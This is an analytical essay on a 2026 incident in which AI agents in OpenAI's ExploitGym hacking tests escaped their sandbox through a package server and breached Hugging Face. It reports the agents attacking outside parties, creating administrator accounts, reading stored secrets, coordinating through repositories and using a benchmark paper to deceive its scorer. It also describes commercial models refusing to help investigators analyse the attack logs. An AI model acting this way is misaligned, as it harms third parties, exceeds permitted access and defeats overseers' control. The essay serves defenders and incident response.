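OpenAI had treated a sandbox with no direct internet connection as isolated, but the agents got out through the package server, which had its own connection. In August OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when a program can reach shared services. A test had pointed to a similar problem months earlier. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the security company Check Point showed that ChatGPT's code sandbox could send data out through a side channel even though it blocked ordinary web traffic. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 20 February 2026, but it does not seem to have applied the general lesson to its research sandboxes.

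Repairing the package server also kept agents off the internet only briefly. After the outage of 4 July, the rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the login that all the sandboxes had shared, and the hacking tests resumed the next day. By 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. These agents may have been unusually good at attacking this server, because the prototype had trained while earlier agents were misusing the server. Even so, a company that updates its software once a month moves much more slowly than these agents did.

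Hugging Face's weaknesses were more ordinary. In its technical account, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists unsafe handling of datasets, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and accepts that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws. The security newsletter tl;dr sec highlights one internal credential that gave the agents administrator rights on every cluster. Security teams have known for decades to avoid sharing powerful credentials, and they can cite this incident as a recent example when they ask for funding.

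The incident also led to repairs. Hugging Face closed both flaws in its dataset processing, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the company's work with OpenAI on the flaws in its package server. Every company that runs the same server can install the update. ExploitGym produces few repairs because it gives agents known flaws. But defenders can also find new flaws without an incident. Researchers found the two PHP flaws of October through audits that used AI models, and an audit of JFrog's server might well have found its flaws too.

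### Speed and noise

According to noze, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, or 44 per cent of the total. That is an average of one action every 11 seconds. OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents quickly used what they found. The credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first returned private data. Later that day, the agents obtained a key to the company's private network about four hours after running their first command on a server.

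These times are useful for planning because they show how long a defender had to interrupt the attack on a Saturday. Cyber ranges can provide similar figures. For example, the fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but AISI published that result almost five months after the intrusion.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. A benchmark gives no credit for failed attempts, but a defender still has to deal with the traces they leave. Hugging Face found that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. SANS, a security training company, reports that the agents' early scouting produced only signals that were each too weak to bring in a member of staff. Hugging Face's software caught the attack by combining such signals.

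Elastic lists habits that distinguished the agents from a careful human. They repeated actions that had already worked, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and searched for terms from the ExploitGym benchmark. Elastic recommends treating these habits as supporting evidence, not as enough reason on their own to block activity. That seems wise, because a criminal's agents would have no reason to mention the benchmark, and newer models may make fewer slips. Carreira, of Hugging Face, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, they asked for a simulation of it. An alarm triggered only by damage would have missed those commands.

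### The models that refused to help

To analyse the attack, Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial models through their providers' services. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and says it did in hours what would usually take days. tl;dr sec noticed that Hugging Face does not mention any refusals by OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face tried them.

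In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's filters stopped a model from carrying out an attack. They had no reason to measure how often such filters would stop somebody investigating one, so their results had not prepared anyone for that problem. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* observes that the same kind of safeguard caused trouble on both sides, because OpenAI had loosened it for the models that attacked while the victim's models still had it.

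Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own infrastructure. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving the company. Hugging Face benefits from this advice because it hosts open-weight models, but its reasons are good. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing feedback with the providers.

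In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the operators of GTG-1002 got Claude's help by saying that they worked for legitimate security firms. A filter that accepted Hugging Face's explanation without proof would probably have accepted theirs too. Providers can check identities instead, as OpenAI did when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security teams after the attack. A company can apply to such a programme in advance, but SANS argues that a procedure for exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

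A small company without the hardware to run a large model may struggle to follow the advice. In July there was also some doubt that American companies would remain free to follow it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

One company's trouble with two models does not show how often filters block investigators. A security team can measure this by submitting the logs of an old incident to several models and counting the refusals. The team would have to repeat the test whenever a provider changed its filters. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing any commercial model on real malicious material before relying on it.

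### Detection at the two companies

About 58 hours passed between the first leak of private data from Hugging Face's servers and the last action the company recovered. OpenAI took much longer to notice anything that led it to the intrusion. Its agents were back on the internet on 8 July, but the alert that started the decisive investigation came on 19 July, almost six days after the attack had ended. An internal team had first seen agents reach the internet 54 days before that alert.

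The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face's staff had no innocent explanation for an intruder in their production systems. OpenAI's 27 June alert concerned scanning inside a research network, and the responders traced it to a test in which models were supposed to hack. They probably thought the test was running roughly as intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that the alert did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

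OpenAI had enough information in June to investigate further, but the people who received the alarm did not know what other teams had seen. According to the technical report, this sort of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A company can therefore buy better sensors and still miss an attack if nobody is responsible for connecting a security alert with a researcher's odd observation.

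Even after the successful alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. For a defender, the five and a half hours between the alert and the start of the shutdown matter as much as the delay before the alert.

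### A monitor tested with hindsight

OpenAI claims that its August monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised.

But OpenAI had improved the monitor with the incident in mind, so a good result on that incident is little evidence of how the monitor would do on the next one. METR did not check the claim.

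The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. To use invented figures, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 100 would produce 200 false alarms in a launch of 20,000 harmless agents. At half an hour each, staff would spend 100 hours resolving them, and people who handle that many false alarms tend to start dismissing alarms. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many runs in which nothing went wrong, so transcripts of the July attack are not enough. A fairer test would leave the monitor unchanged, try it on incidents OpenAI had not used to improve it, such as AISI's, and report both the attacks it missed and the harmless runs it flagged.

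Someone also has to act on an alarm. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied in June, staff who wanted to let the run continue would have had to show that the alarm was false. The rule would still have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing Hugging Face's credentials on 11 July, which took them 26 minutes. The benefit of the new system therefore depends on catching an attack earlier, which OpenAI says the system would have done.

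### What the security officers recommended

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) went through review by hundreds of security chiefs and sorts its advice into actions for the week, the month and the quarter. Rob T. Lee, one of its authors, summarised it for SANS and told readers to discount his enthusiasm accordingly. Both organisations also sell training on such subjects. Much of the advice was standard before July:

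| Recommendation | Standard before July? | What the incident added |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate whatever runs untrusted code, limit permissions and use short-lived credentials | Yes | A costly example |
| Plant decoy credentials, systems and datasets | Yes | A reason to expect that agents will fall for them |
| Practise rebuilding systems from clean copies | Yes | Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure |
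| Give each AI agent strict limits, a named owner and someone authorised to shut it down | Partly | Agents attacked outsiders without being asked |
| Review insurance and legal liability for what agents do | Partly | A real case with unsettled questions |
| Expect misleading traces in an attacker's logs | Partly | Benchmark code that looked like malicious software |
| Keep a tested open-weight model for investigations | Rarely | The refusals by commercial models |

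The published accounts of the July incident do not describe a decoy catching any agent, which weakens the case for using them. SANS says that agents cannot easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones. Zscaler, which sells security products, notes that the Alliance had recommended decoys before the incident and became more specific afterwards. Decoys may work very well, and AISI or somebody else could test this by filling a cyber range with them and counting how many agents take them.

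The advice about misleading traces has better support. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate real damage from false leads, including benchmark code that resembled rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Rebuilding the affected machines was safer than deciding which code was harmless.

SANS Internet Storm Center thinks the most useful lessons are the old ones about isolation and credentials, while the Alliance warns that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Both can be right, because better use of credentials would have made the attack on Hugging Face harder and limited the damage but would not have removed the unknown flaws. Evron, who hosted the July meeting, came away with the lesson that "agents find a way" (*Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*).

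### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had better access to its models' test scores than anyone else, so its response to the incident is a fair indication of what it had not learned from those scores. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and had shut down nearly all work with the prototype's model family by 23 July. Two days later, it stopped all training of the prototype and the models derived from it.

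OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, it wrote that some research was slowly resuming but that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Before the incident, the company had monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models in these hacking tests. It now requires such monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

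OpenAI already knew from the scores that its models could exploit software, but it had not concluded that they might use this skill on the test environment itself, or at least had not acted on that conclusion. Its president, Greg Brockman, came close to admitting this when, according to Forlini, he told reporters that models now have so many capabilities that people can lose track of any one of them.

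Some of the changes aren't evidence of what OpenAI learned from the incident. OpenAI says it was also responding to the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and it could have learned about those capabilities from tests. It was under public pressure too. But delaying its most important training run was expensive, and OpenAI could have found a cheaper way if it had only wanted to look responsible.

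Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that the incident also prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. Anthropic's own test results had given it no reason to do so.

### What tests can do that incidents can't

ExploitGym appeared two months before the intrusion. A security chief who read it in May could have learned that AI agents could turn known flaws into working attacks, and started limiting permissions and rehearsing a response before anyone was harmed. Incident reports come too late to help the first victim, and can come too late to help the second, because in several cases nobody noticed the intrusion for months.

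Benchmarks can give defenders an early warning, but only if they interpret the scores correctly. A low average score is compatible with a serious risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts, because only one route has to work. In July, SANS Internet Storm Center cited benchmarks such as ExploitGym as a reason for calm because the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

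Tests also make it possible to compare models, as AISI did when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Comparing two intrusions would be less informative because the victim, the attacker's aims and the number of attempts would all differ.

A company can test its own defences too. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July after fixing the flaws it knew about. If it had first let its models attack the rebuilt server on a network with no outside connection, they might have found the next flaw without causing harm. OpenAI now plans to have its models test its security controls continuously.

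An incident can lead defenders to prepare only for a repeat of the same attack. OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes, which closes the route the agents used in July. That change would not have helped AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access, or Anthropic, whose test environment had a connection left open by mistake. Even within OpenAI, the agents that attacked the internal network on 19 July used a different method, based on an already public flaw. Elastic used mock data to replay the Hugging Face intrusion through its own product. This was a useful check, but Elastic knew in advance what the product had to find. A better exercise would change the order and methods of the attack and keep its timing secret from the defenders.

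### How much to publish

Defenders can learn from an incident only if somebody describes it. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information from OpenAI, which promised a technical report without giving a date. Three days later, Hugging Face published its own long account "because the technique matters more than the incident", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Its CEO, Delangue, had already asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

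With these details, Elastic could match the attack to its detection rules within weeks, and users of JFrog's server learned that they needed to update it. But attackers read the same documents and can act before every owner has installed a fix. A later flaw in the same product illustrates the danger. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) describes the flaw, which was known by 28 August, and on 2 September the American cybersecurity agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers were already using. The advisory does not connect this flaw to the July incident.

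Models can also read these documents. In July, the agents found the ExploitGym paper and its code online and used them to plan how to deceive the scorer. A detailed account of how agents escaped from one test may therefore be available to agents in later tests.

The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately, wait for a fix and then publish. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July and publicly named the product on 28 July. This approach works well for a flaw that a vendor can fix, but less well for a general method, which stays useful to attackers after the fix. Most defenders don't need the full method, because they can act on the type of weakness, the times of events, the signals that staff missed and the software version that contains the fix. Investigators and makers of detection tools need more detail, which companies could share with them privately.

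OpenAI's August report describes the attack in considerable technical detail but omits how much reasoning the agents used, which would have helped defenders estimate the cost of a similar attack. A legal duty to report might not fill such gaps because, as The Next Web points out, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack.

### Evidence for particular decisions

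Some decisions need both kinds of evidence, because an incident can reveal a problem that a test can then measure.

| Defender's decision | Most useful evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to prepare for attacks by AI agents | Benchmarks and cyber ranges | They can give a warning before anyone is harmed |
| Whether a new model calls for a review of defences | The same tests, run on old and new models | Different incidents do not allow a fair comparison |
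| Which software to update now | Vendors' notices and incident reports | They identify the product and the repair |
| How quickly staff must respond | Timed records of real intrusions, followed by drills | The records include weekends and missed alarms |
| When to stop a suspicious test or agent | Incidents in which staff let one continue | They show how people misread an ambiguous alert |
| Whether existing alarms would work | A surprise test on the company's own network | A replay of a known attack is too easy |
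| Which model to use for investigating an attack | A trial with the company's own old logs | Refusals vary by provider and change over time |
| How much to spend on this risk compared with others | Counts of attacks and losses among a known number of companies | Neither a score nor a single incident gives a frequency |
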